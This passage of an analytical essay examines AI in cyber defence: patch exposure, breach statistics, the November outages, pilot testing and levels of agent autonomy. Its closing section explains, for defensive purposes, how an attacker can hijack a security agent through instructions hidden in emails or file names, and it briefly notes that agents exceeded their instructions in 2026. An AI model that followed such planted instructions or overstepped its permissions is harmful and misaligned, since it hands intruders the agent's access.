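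Analysts overruled the agent in seven cases it had called malicious. Judging by the published totals, they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody reinvestigated the cases. In Bono's trial, false reassurance from the AI led analysts to miss many more malicious emails than the control group, which worked without it.

Practitioners are aware of this risk. Those who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on LLMs as a greater concern than invented facts. One argued that LLMs should "tend more towards false positives", because an analyst can discard a false alarm but a missed attack may be very expensive. In the worked example, however, if the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, analysts would get 9,999 more false alarms per million events, and the detector could catch at most one more malicious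 event.

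## Weighing defenders' gains against attackers' use of AI

An organisation can get much better at stopping attacks and still be less safe if attackers have improved more. IBM's savings figures can't be used to tell whether this has happened, because they compare users of AI with non-users in the same year, when both face the same attackers. Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum made a broader claim in the press release posted by Mondo Visione, saying that "AI has the potential to shift the balance towards defenders". The word "potential" makes this hard to refute. Joshi was more guarded in October, when he told Zorz (2026) in *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* that AI was accelerating both offence and defence, and that the opportunity "depends on getting the fundamentals right".

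### Who has the head start

Defenders have some natural advantages. A software company can search its source code for flaws before release, whereas an attacker often has only the finished program. An organisation can inspect its own computers openly, while an intruder has to avoid being noticed. If the software company finds a flaw first, a single patch can protect every customer.

Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic, Amazon and many other companies used this kind of reasoning in an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counts nearly 130 signatories. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported the letter on 27 August, and the World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) covered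 it on 14 September.

The signatories argue that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years, and that they have a "defenders' window" in which to do it. They also expect AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, as capable models spread around the world. The lead they describe is therefore temporary, and any weakness defenders leave in place will still be there when attackers have equally good tools.

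The letter calls on every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident in progress, and on governments and AI companies to fund help where money is short, but it sets no sums or deadlines. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more specific. From 11 September, it requires vulnerabilities to be reported within 24 hours, as The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* points out. Several signatories, including CrowdStrike and Check Point, sell the kind of product the letter recommends.

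In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who now works in venture capital, also calls AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. She says it lets companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities.

Finding more flaws only helps if somebody fixes them, and the pessimists' case is strongest here. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who thinks AI is "not quite as good at creating patches for bugs" as at exploiting them. Kramer (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Models Point to a Shift Defenders Are Not Ready For* that staged patching, in which a company tries a patch on a few machines before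 installing it on the rest, is too slow for attacks run by AI agents.

Pessimists can also point out that attackers have long needed only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. A company that fixes 99% of 1,000 flaws still has ten left. But an intruder usually has to move from the first computer to something valuable, and each step gives the defenders another chance to notice. The letter's signatories therefore recommend several layers of protection ("defense in depth") and giving each user and program only the access it needs.

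Defenders who search first can still help attackers, because a patch shows where the flaw was. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November that attackers were using LLMs to identify flaws from the patches that fix them. Customers who are slow to install a patch may therefore be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw.

None of these people argues against using AI for defence, but they disagree about whether flaws can be fixed as quickly as they are found. Kramer, whose company Cato Networks sells a unified security platform, recommends using one.

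### Days exposed

For a single flaw, a simple measure of the balance is:

Days exposed = days until patched − days until attacked

Both times run from the day the flaw becomes public. If the patch comes before the first attack, the exposure is zero. In an invented example, AI speeds up both sides:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days until patched | 30 | 15 |
| Days until attacked | 20 | 2 |
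| Days exposed | 10 | 13 |

The defenders patch twice as fast but are exposed for three days longer, because they saved 15 days while the attackers saved 18. They would have to patch within 12 days to bring their exposure back down to ten.

Defenders in the example also have more room to speed up than attackers do. Attackers who already strike after two days can get at most two days faster, unless they find flaws before the public does. If defenders patched in five days instead of 15, their exposure would fall to three days.

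### What the 2026 reports measured

The annual reports published in 2026 mostly describe 2025. The telecoms company Verizon collects cases from police forces, investigators and insurers for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43.

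Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that in 2025 attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was one day before the patch in 2024 and 63 days after it in 2018.

| | Previous year | Latest year |
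|---|---|---|
| Median days until fully patched (Verizon) | 32 | 43 |
| Mean days until attacked (Mandiant) | −1 | −7 |
| Difference | 33 | 50 |

These figures don't show that a typical organisation was exposed for 50 days, because they cover different sets of flaws and start from different moments. Mandiant also measures the time to the first attack on anyone, and most organisations won't be the first victim. The patching time depends on the definition too. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of only nine days from detection to repair, the same as before. Abbasi works for Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon's patching records. Verizon's longer time is for fixing a flaw "fully", which presumably means on every affected machine.

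A mean can also be far from the typical case. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws three days after each is patched, and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The mean is (9 × 3 − 97) ÷ 10 = −7 days, yet anyone who patched within two days would have been safe from nine of the ten. In Verizon's data, attackers had used 29% of the flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities before those flaws were publicly disclosed (jcmunera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Quick patching could have helped with many of the other 71%.

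AI is unlikely to be the main reason that attacks now come so early. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, but 64 days of that fall had happened by 2024, when AI models were much worse at finding flaws. Attacks on flaws without a patch did not surge in 2025 either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 90 such flaws that year, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found a much larger rise, from 71 to 146, in the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited. If the two counts are comparable, most of the growth was in attacks that came after disclosure, when patching can help.

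Patching seems to have slowed because there was more to patch. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 50% more critical vulnerabilities to patch than the year before. CIS's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, since reports of flaws keep increasing while the capacity to fix them doesn't. Abbasi argues that no gradual increase in staff or tools can close the gap, and recommends automated repair.

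Abbasi's own numbers fit this account poorly. Qualys counts every copy of a flaw on every machine, using the government's list of exploited flaws:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed flaws | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Repaired within 28 days | 216 million | 343 million |

Security teams repaired about 59% more vulnerabilities in 2025, but their workload grew by 78%. Both increases may be partly due to Qualys monitoring more machines. The share of vulnerabilities still open after 28 days fell from about 45% at the start of Qualys's four-year series to 35%.

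These figures show little about what AI can do for patching, because few organisations were using it for that. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than half of organisations reported using AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities. The patching data also predate the surge in the use of AI to find flaws, so the pressure on both defenders and attackers has probably increased since.

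An average also hides large differences between defenders. Google can find and remove a flaw in new Chrome code before any user has that version, so no user is exposed. A hospital may depend on an old machine whose maker no longer issues patches, so any new flaws AI finds in it only give attackers more ways in. In Qualys's data, 9% of the copies, roughly 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed in the near term. The balance could therefore shift towards defenders at Google and towards attackers at the hospital in the same year.

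### How IBM counted AI-enabled breaches

IBM's 2026 figures are the most widely quoted evidence of attackers' gains. IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, 56% more than the year before, and that these breaches cost an average of $6 million.

The victims decided what counted as AI-enabled. FM Magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes the result as the share of organisations that suffered a malicious attack and "reported that it was AI-driven". Some uses of AI are much easier to recognise than others. A finance director who took instructions from a fake video of the chief executive will probably know that AI was involved, but someone who received an AI-polished email may not.

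Deepfakes (convincing fake voices or videos) made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks in IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), followed by malicious software at 19% and phishing at 17%. (Baker Donelson gives 19% for phishing.) A year earlier, phishing was the most common at 37%, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more*. If the totals are comparable, AI-written phishing fell from about 5.9% of breaches (0.37 × 16%) to 4.3% (0.17 × 25%). It is hard to believe that criminals were using AI less for their emails, so victims may just have stopped noticing when AI wrote them.

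The 56% is the rise from 16% to 25% (25 ÷ 16 = 1.56), but IBM may have used different bases for the two percentages. In the 2025 report, as ITPro quotes it, AI was involved in 16% of "data breaches", and AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* repeats the figure as a share of "all breaches". The 25% for 2026 is a share of malicious breaches only, which were 55% of the total. The others came from human error and IT failures. The choice of base decides whether there was a rise at all:

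- If the 16% refers to malicious breaches, the share rose from 16% to 25%, as IBM says.
- If it refers to all breaches, the matching figure for 2026 is 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 14%, and the share fell.

IBM's loose wording in 2025 is the more likely explanation, because it would make little sense to ask the victim of an IT failure whether the attacker had used AI.

IBM tells executives that AI-driven attacks were "adding an average of USD 1 million per breach", which is the difference between the $6 million average for those attacks and the overall average of $4.99 million. But the overall average includes accidental breaches, so it isn't the right comparison. The attackers' choice of victims also affects the average. Most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, with the highest concentration in finance and energy, and the average for all breaches in finance, with or without AI, was $6.3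 million. The sample is also small, at about 83 organisations, because 55% of the 602 studied had a malicious breach and a quarter of those blamed AI.

In Britain, 22% of organisations reported AI-generated attacks, yet the average cost of a breach fell to £3.13 million. IBM suggests that investment in defence helped, and it may have, but the British sample is too small and too varied to show this.

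### What investigators have seen

Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins in 2025, and Kutscher does not regard that year as the one in which breaches were the direct result of AI. He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". In the cases Mandiant investigated, organisations discovered the intrusion themselves 52% of the time, up from 43%, but the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11.

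Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers who had misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, most of them old, as jcmunera explains. The median technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malicious software, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", because attackers were automating methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

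Anthropic sounds more worried in its own analysis of 832 banned accounts from almost the same period. It found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and concluded that this makes them more dangerous. Both conclusions can be right, because a familiar technique is a new threat when used by someone who couldn't carry it out before. Both studies cover only people Anthropic caught, so they leave out attackers who escaped notice or ran an open model on a private computer.

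CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025, a figure that News Times (2026) repeats. The phrase describes the attackers rather than how they used AI, so the count could have risen because established groups started using AI to translate their emails, even if their attacks became no more frequent or harmful.

Verizon warned that its assessment might already be out of date, according to CGTN (2026), and its data did not cover Anthropic's Mythos model. Google has also identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes AI helped to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the plan. One case can't establish a trend, but Verizon's data made this kind of attack look rare.

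### The November outages and the cost of faster patching

By late 2026 defenders were finding more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to Qualys figures in The Straits Times. A series of outages that month drew attention to the risks of installing so many fixes.

Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had delays in its banking transactions on the 16th, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages on the 17th. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. (Someone did breach an unclassified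 CIA system, but that was a separate incident.)

Officials and outside experts suspected that hurried patching caused the outages. The best evidence concerns the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the agency patched PHP flaws that AI had helped to find. The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The Straits Times' headline calls the surge in patches the "likely" cause. That is a reasonable guess about the month as a whole, but nobody has traced most of the individual failures to the surge.

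Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told the Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Suppose one fix in 1,000 breaks something important. A company that installs 60 fixes a month would have a serious failure about every 17 months, while one that installs 1,200 would have more than one a month. Skipping tests to save time would also raise the failure rate per fix.

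Days exposed is therefore an incomplete measure, because a company can reduce it to almost nothing and still suffer more damage from its own patches than attackers would have caused. OpenAI and the other signatories of the August letter anticipated part of this problem. Where a patch would disrupt an essential service, they recommend "compensating controls", such as disconnecting the vulnerable machine from the internet, until somebody can repair it safely.

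Most flaws don't need an emergency patch. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. But it is hard to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. In 2025, organisations that used Qualys repaired 63.7 million copies of flaws before the US government listed those flaws as exploited. That was 30% more than in 2024, but the share of the total fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

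Verizon found that the chance of renewed attacks on an exploited flaw falls by roughly half after 30 days, by half again at 90 days, and once more at around nine months. A day of exposure is therefore more dangerous soon after the first attacks than half a year later. A company that rushes patches only for flaws under attack now can test the rest properly.

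## Deciding what to adopt and how much to let AI do alone

A company that needs security tools now has to choose them before researchers have settled how much AI helps. The second part of the white paper gives executives four steps: align AI with the organisation's priorities, check that the organisation is ready, validate the tool in a pilot, then scale it up and monitor it. The World Economic Forum sets no numerical thresholds for any step, so each organisation has to choose its own.

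### Does the problem need AI?

To align AI with its priorities, an organisation has to decide which security problem it most wants to solve and whether solving it requires AI. The World Economic Forum tells CISOs to ask whether "standard automation" would be cheaper and less risky. Often it would be. For example, a script can cancel an employee's passwords as soon as the personnel department records their last day. The rule never changes, so an LLM would only add cost and a chance of error. Suspicious emails are harder to handle with a script, because nobody can list every form a scam might take.

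The research firm Gartner (2025) similarly recommends agents where the work requires decisions, ordinary automation for routine workflows, and assistants for simple retrieval.

This step may need only a few weeks of records, enough to show where analysts' time goes and which incidents did the most harm. The Forum also recommends "quick wins" to keep executives interested. This is politically sensible, but it favours work that is easy to measure. A team can measure the minutes saved per alert within a month, but it may not discover a missed intruder for a year. A project is already in trouble if nobody can name the figure that the tool is supposed to change.

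According to the white paper, small firms should pick one or two uses tied to their most serious risks. For the online shop in the earlier example, those might be a better email filter and a backup that the staff have tried restoring, though the backup needs no AI.

### Readiness, and whether to build or buy

An organisation next decides whether to go ahead now or fix something else first. The World Economic Forum lists what should be in place, including documented workflows, complete data, compatible systems, skilled staff and clear ownership. An organisation can test its data by checking whether an analyst could reconstruct 20 past incidents from its stored logs. If the logs for eight of them are missing, an AI tool would have lacked that evidence too.

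A lack of skills was the most common obstacle in the Outlook survey, but analysts don't always wait for training. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, so at least 43% use AI without one. This is the clearest warning sign at this step, because those SOCs haven't decided which answers analysts must check. Elastic sells security software, though this finding reflects poorly on its customers.

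Accountability for AI is unsettled too. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders, asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable. The technology function got 29% of the answers, a dedicated AI leader or team 26%, and the CISO or cyber function 17%. Any of these could work if everyone knows who is accountable before the tool starts acting.

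The white paper compares buying AI tools with building them. Buying is faster and requires fewer specialists, but the customer has less control over its data and may find it hard to leave the supplier. A company that builds its own tool can fit it to its work, but then has to maintain it. Many organisations do some of both. The Forum suggests first checking whether existing security products include the necessary AI, and it advises small firms to use those features and train a few staff.

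According to the white paper, building costs more at first and less in the long term. How long that takes depends on the prices. Suppose building a tool costs $600,000 and maintaining it costs $150,000 a year, while a commercial product costs $100,000 to install and $250,000 a year. The totals are equal after *t* years, in thousands of dollars, when:

600 + 150*t* = 100 + 250*t*, so *t* = 5

If the tool is obsolete after three years, the company has spent $200,000 more by building it.

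AI coding tools may change this calculation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it. If coding agents halved the building cost to $300,000, the company would break even after two years. But the survey covers software of all kinds, and a faulty security tool is more dangerous than most because it can miss attacks without anyone noticing.

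However a company gets the tool, somebody has to connect it to the company's other systems. Alharbi (2026), in *What are the hidden costs of a fragmented cybersecurity strategy?*, argues that adding products often adds complexity instead of security, because alerts stay in separate systems. Alharbi runs managed security services at a Saudi technology company and so has an interest in customers outsourcing all their security work. The warning still seems right, particularly for a team that already ignores many of its dashboards.

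### A pilot that can fail

PETRONAS, Malaysia's state oil company, ran a six-month pilot in its SOC. It ranked possible uses of AI by how much analyst time each task took, how often the incidents recurred, how consistent the task was and how relevant it was to risk. Other organisations could easily copy this. A ten-minute task that recurs 900 times a month takes 150 hours a month, while a six-hour task that recurs five times takes 30. The ten-minute task is the better candidate, even if analysts complain more about the six-hour one.

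PETRONAS reports that within three months it cut response and resolution times by 30–40% and improved the time new analysts needed to get up to speed by 50%. It extended the system gradually, using performance figures and analysts' feedback. The World Economic Forum doesn't say when the three months began or whether the incidents were as difficult as before. Response times can also fall because AI closes real attacks as harmless, and the case study includes no figure for missed attacks.

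The Forum recommends that pilots have success criteria and "go/no-go decision points", but gives no example. Suppose a bank wants AI to close harmless alerts without human review. The bank tests the AI on 300 simulated attacks, and the AI escalates every one.

The AI's true miss rate could still be about 1%. An AI that misses one attack in 100 has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 chance of catching all 300, so it would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 tests.

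| True miss rate | Chance of a perfect score on 300 attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The test can also fail good tools. An AI that misses only one attack in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. The bank could allow one miss, but the upper limit would then rise to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 imitations without a miss. Whether 1% is good enough depends partly on how many attacks the bank's analysts miss, so the bank should test them on the same 300 imitations without AI.

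All of this assumes that the imitations resemble the attacks the bank will face, and that they differ from one another. Three hundred versions of one phishing email are closer to one test than to three hundred. The experiment by Tsegai and colleagues had this weakness. The bank also needs a limit on how many alerts reach its analysts, because otherwise an AI could catch every attack by escalating everything. It should write down both limits before the pilot starts, because a team that extends the deadline and rewrites the criteria after a bad result is no longer testing the AI.

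A firm with ten employees can't stage 300 attacks to test a tool. The white paper advises small firms to run a quick, cheap trial and be ready to drop the idea. If a tool only gives advice, the firm mainly needs to know whether it saves time, and two weeks may be enough to find out. Before letting a tool act alone, the firm should ask the supplier how many attacks it has tested the tool on and how many the tool missed.

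### Scaling up and keeping watch

After a successful pilot, the organisation decides how far and how quickly to extend the tool. It needs evidence that the results hold in other offices, on other kinds of alerts and at full volume. The World Economic Forum warns that AI models can become less effective over time, which happens when attackers or the organisation's own systems change.

The bank could keep staging 25 attacks a month. If the AI's miss rate rose to 10%, a month's tests would have a 93% chance of revealing at least one miss (1 − 0.9²⁵), and a year of testing would add 300 results. The bank should also repeat the full test when the supplier replaces the underlying model. And it needs a way to switch the AI off, as Standard Chartered has.

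Costs can rise faster than expected after a pilot, because AI companies commonly charge by the amount of text their models process. At an invented price of 20 cents per alert, a pilot with 500 alerts a day would cost $100 a day. At the Illinois centre's 24,000 alerts a day, the same tool would cost $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. KPMG (2026) found that only 15% of organisations with a full view of their AI costs reported an established return, compared with 3% of other organisations.

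Another warning sign is that analysts stop overruling the AI. The AI may have become very good, or the analysts may have stopped checking its work. The World Economic Forum tells small firms to expand only projects with clear, measurable benefits, and to review the costs and risks regularly as those projects grow.

### Four levels of autonomy

An organisation that has adopted a tool still has to decide what the tool may do without asking. The World Economic Forum describes four levels:

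| Level | What the AI does | What people do | The white paper's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Organises information | Work out the response | AI summarises alerts |
| Recommend | Proposes a specific action | Approve it first | AI flags a malicious file and an analyst clicks "quarantine" |
| Execute, with override | Takes reversible actions | Watch and step in | AI blocks a suspicious internet address |
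| Execute independently | Acts with no live supervision | Audit afterwards, or use a "supervisor" AI | AI fends off a flood of traffic |

Buyers should be careful with the phrase "human-in-the-loop", because the Forum applies it to both middle levels. At one, the AI only recommends and nothing happens until a person agrees, while at the other a person can override the AI's action but sees it only after it has happened.

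The Forum's rule is that the risk and reversibility of an action decide the level. An action can be easy to undo and still do harm in the meantime, so it helps to put both into one calculation. Let *B* be the extra damage that the AI prevents by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the damage it does by acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real is greater than:

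C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose, using invented amounts, that immediately disconnecting an infected laptop prevents $9,800 of damage, and disconnecting a healthy one wastes $200 of work. The AI should disconnect the laptop if the chance of infection is above 2%, so it shouldn't act on a detector whose alerts are real only 1% of the time. If disconnecting a shop's payment server would prevent $40,000 of damage when it's infected but lose $60,000 of sales when it isn't, the chance has to be above 60%. So it can make sense to give the same AI, with the same accuracy, more autonomy on one machine than on another.

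Four common actions belong at different levels:

- **Dropping traffic during a flood attack: execute independently.** Attackers can send requests from thousands of computers at once to knock a website offline, and no person can review the addresses quickly enough. Each block affects one address and can expire after an hour. The company should cap the share of its normal customers that the AI may block. A conventional program may be able to do the whole job.
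- **Quarantining a suspected phishing email: execute, with override.** A delay gives employees time to click, and the recipient or an analyst can release a genuine email later. This only works if the recipient gets a notice, because nobody asks for an email they don't know about.
- **Wiping an infected server: recommend.** A false alarm would destroy a working system, and a correct alarm would destroy evidence of how the intruder got in. An analyst should confirm that a good backup exists and that investigators have a copy. The AI can prepare all this, and cutting the server off from the network will often buy enough time.
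- **Telling customers and regulators about a breach: assist.** The company can't take back a false statement, and it usually has hours or days to write one, so machine speed gains little. AI can assemble the timeline and a first draft, while a person decides what to say.

In the PwC survey, 47% of executives were comfortable with AI agents quarantining or deleting phishing emails, and almost as many (46%) were comfortable with the more drastic step of agents removing malicious software and repairing systems. The survey's options group actions that differ a lot in how easy they are to undo, such as quarantining an email and deleting it, so an organisation should decide how much autonomy to give AI for each action separately.

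PwC also adds a useful condition to the Forum's rule: where an outcome must be right every time, the agent's output should first pass through a control that "the agent cannot influence". One such control would be a backup that the agent has no permission to delete, which makes the agent's mistakes much less damaging.

### Forecasts about agents

The World Economic Forum is optimistic about agents in the white paper's third part. It compares them to an "autonomous cyber immune system" and cites a press release in which Gartner predicts that they will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. In the headline of the same release, Gartner predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, which it attributes to rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The white paper mentions this forecast only in an endnote, as part of the release's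 title.

The forecasts don't contradict each other, since the surviving projects could make many decisions. But the 15% is nearly impossible to check. A spam filter sorts millions of emails, and the result could depend on whether each one counts as a decision. Cancellations are easier to count, though a high number need not mean failure, since the Forum itself advises companies to end weak pilots quickly. Gartner doesn't say how its 40% compares with the cancellation rate for other new technology, and neither forecast is specific to cybersecurity.

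Gartner also wrote in June 2025 that models lacked the maturity to reach complex business goals alone. Models have improved a great deal since, so that reason is now weaker. The concern about cost has held up better. According to Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026), nearly half of the business leaders in KPMG's second-quarter survey had scaled back AI agents because costs outweighed benefits. SecurityBrief describes the finding more broadly, as companies scaling back or pausing "AI initiatives". Scaling back isn't cancelling, so the finding only partly supports Gartner's forecast.

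Buyers should also check that a product sold as an AI agent is one. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents had real ones, and that many of the others had renamed older chatbots and automation. One way to test this is to hide the log that the product normally searches first. An agent should look elsewhere, whereas a fixed script will stop or report that it found nothing.

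The white paper cites a KPMG figure that 88% of enterprises are investing in agents. Far fewer security teams use them. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint in which 25% of teams were using agents, 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption within two years and 20% had no plans. One respondent said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". That is true of wiping a server, but a slow agent may be useless during a flood attack. Among the leaders PwC surveyed, 22% would authorise fully autonomous defence, 38% would allow partial autonomy and 36% wanted people to lead throughout.

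KPMG's September 2026 survey, *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), covers 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries, who answered in July and August. Geller (2026), in *Businesses expand AI's cybersecurity uses as comfort with technology grows*, reports that only 8% of organisations still experimenting with AI had deployed AI-assisted cyber defence. That figure can't be compared directly with the 77% in the Outlook survey, because it leaves out every organisation that is further along with AI. Some respondents may also have an email filter that uses AI but not count it as AI-assisted defence.

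*KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security* (Sugue, 2026) gives other figures from the survey. The share of organisations reporting significant use of agents by employees rose from 25% in the first quarter to 34%. While 86% are adapting their cybersecurity operations in response to AI-related threats, many may be writing policies instead of buying AI. Only 12% consistently compare the value of AI with its cost across the organisation, so most couldn't say whether their AI security tools are worth the cost.

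KPMG, which advises companies on managing AI, also found that 86% of organisations with established returns had a formal system for doing so, compared with 31% of those still experimenting. Such systems may improve returns, but companies already getting returns from AI also have more reason to build them. The survey excluded organisations with annual revenue below $50 million, so it offers little evidence about small firms.

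### Lost skills, over-reliance and hijacked agents

Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* gives another Gartner forecast, that 75% of SOC teams will lose some of their basic analysis skills by 2030. The number is a guess like the others, but the loss is plausible because junior analysts learn by working through routine alerts, which companies give to AI first. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, Gartner analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard expect fewer junior roles and greater dependence on senior staff. Companies that stop training junior analysts will eventually have trouble filling senior roles.

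PETRONAS's experience could be a counterexample, since its new analysts got up to speed much sooner with AI. But they may have learned to do the job only with AI. The company could find out by giving them old cases with the AI switched off. The World Economic Forum recommends rehearsing AI failures for a similar reason. A SOC could also have each analyst investigate a few cases a week unaided, before seeing the AI's verdict. This would keep analysts in practice, and any disagreements would also serve as a check on the AI.

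D'Hoinne and Shoard consider full automation of a SOC impossible, partly because it would require flawless accuracy. I find this argument too strong, because human analysts aren't flawless either. A better reason to keep people involved is that they can notice mistakes the AI doesn't recognise.

Having a person approve every action can still give a company little protection if that person doesn't check each one carefully. In Microsoft's phishing trial, wrong reassurance from AI made analysts miss many more malicious emails. An analyst with 240 approvals in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, and will probably spend less after a week of correct recommendations. The company could put a few wrong recommendations into a test queue and count how many the analyst rejects. If the analyst approves them all, an AI set to "recommend" is in practice operating at the "execute independently"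 level.

An attacker can also hijack a security agent by hiding an instruction in material it has to read, such as emails, web pages and file names. The instruction might be to treat a certain address as safe, and the agent may follow it as if it came from its owner. KPMG warns that agents are becoming targets because they often hold corporate identities, meaning accounts with access to the company's systems. Hijacking an agent with an administrator's account could give an intruder the same access as stealing an administrator's password. Agents can also exceed their instructions without any attacker, as several AI developers reported in 2026.

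The white paper suggests that a supervisor AI could check what an independent agent does. This may catch ordinary errors, but if both read a malicious email, the supervisor could follow the same hidden instruction as the agent. Fixed limits on the agent's account are harder to bypass this way. If an agent that sorts email has no permission to change passwords or delete backups, an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to do either.
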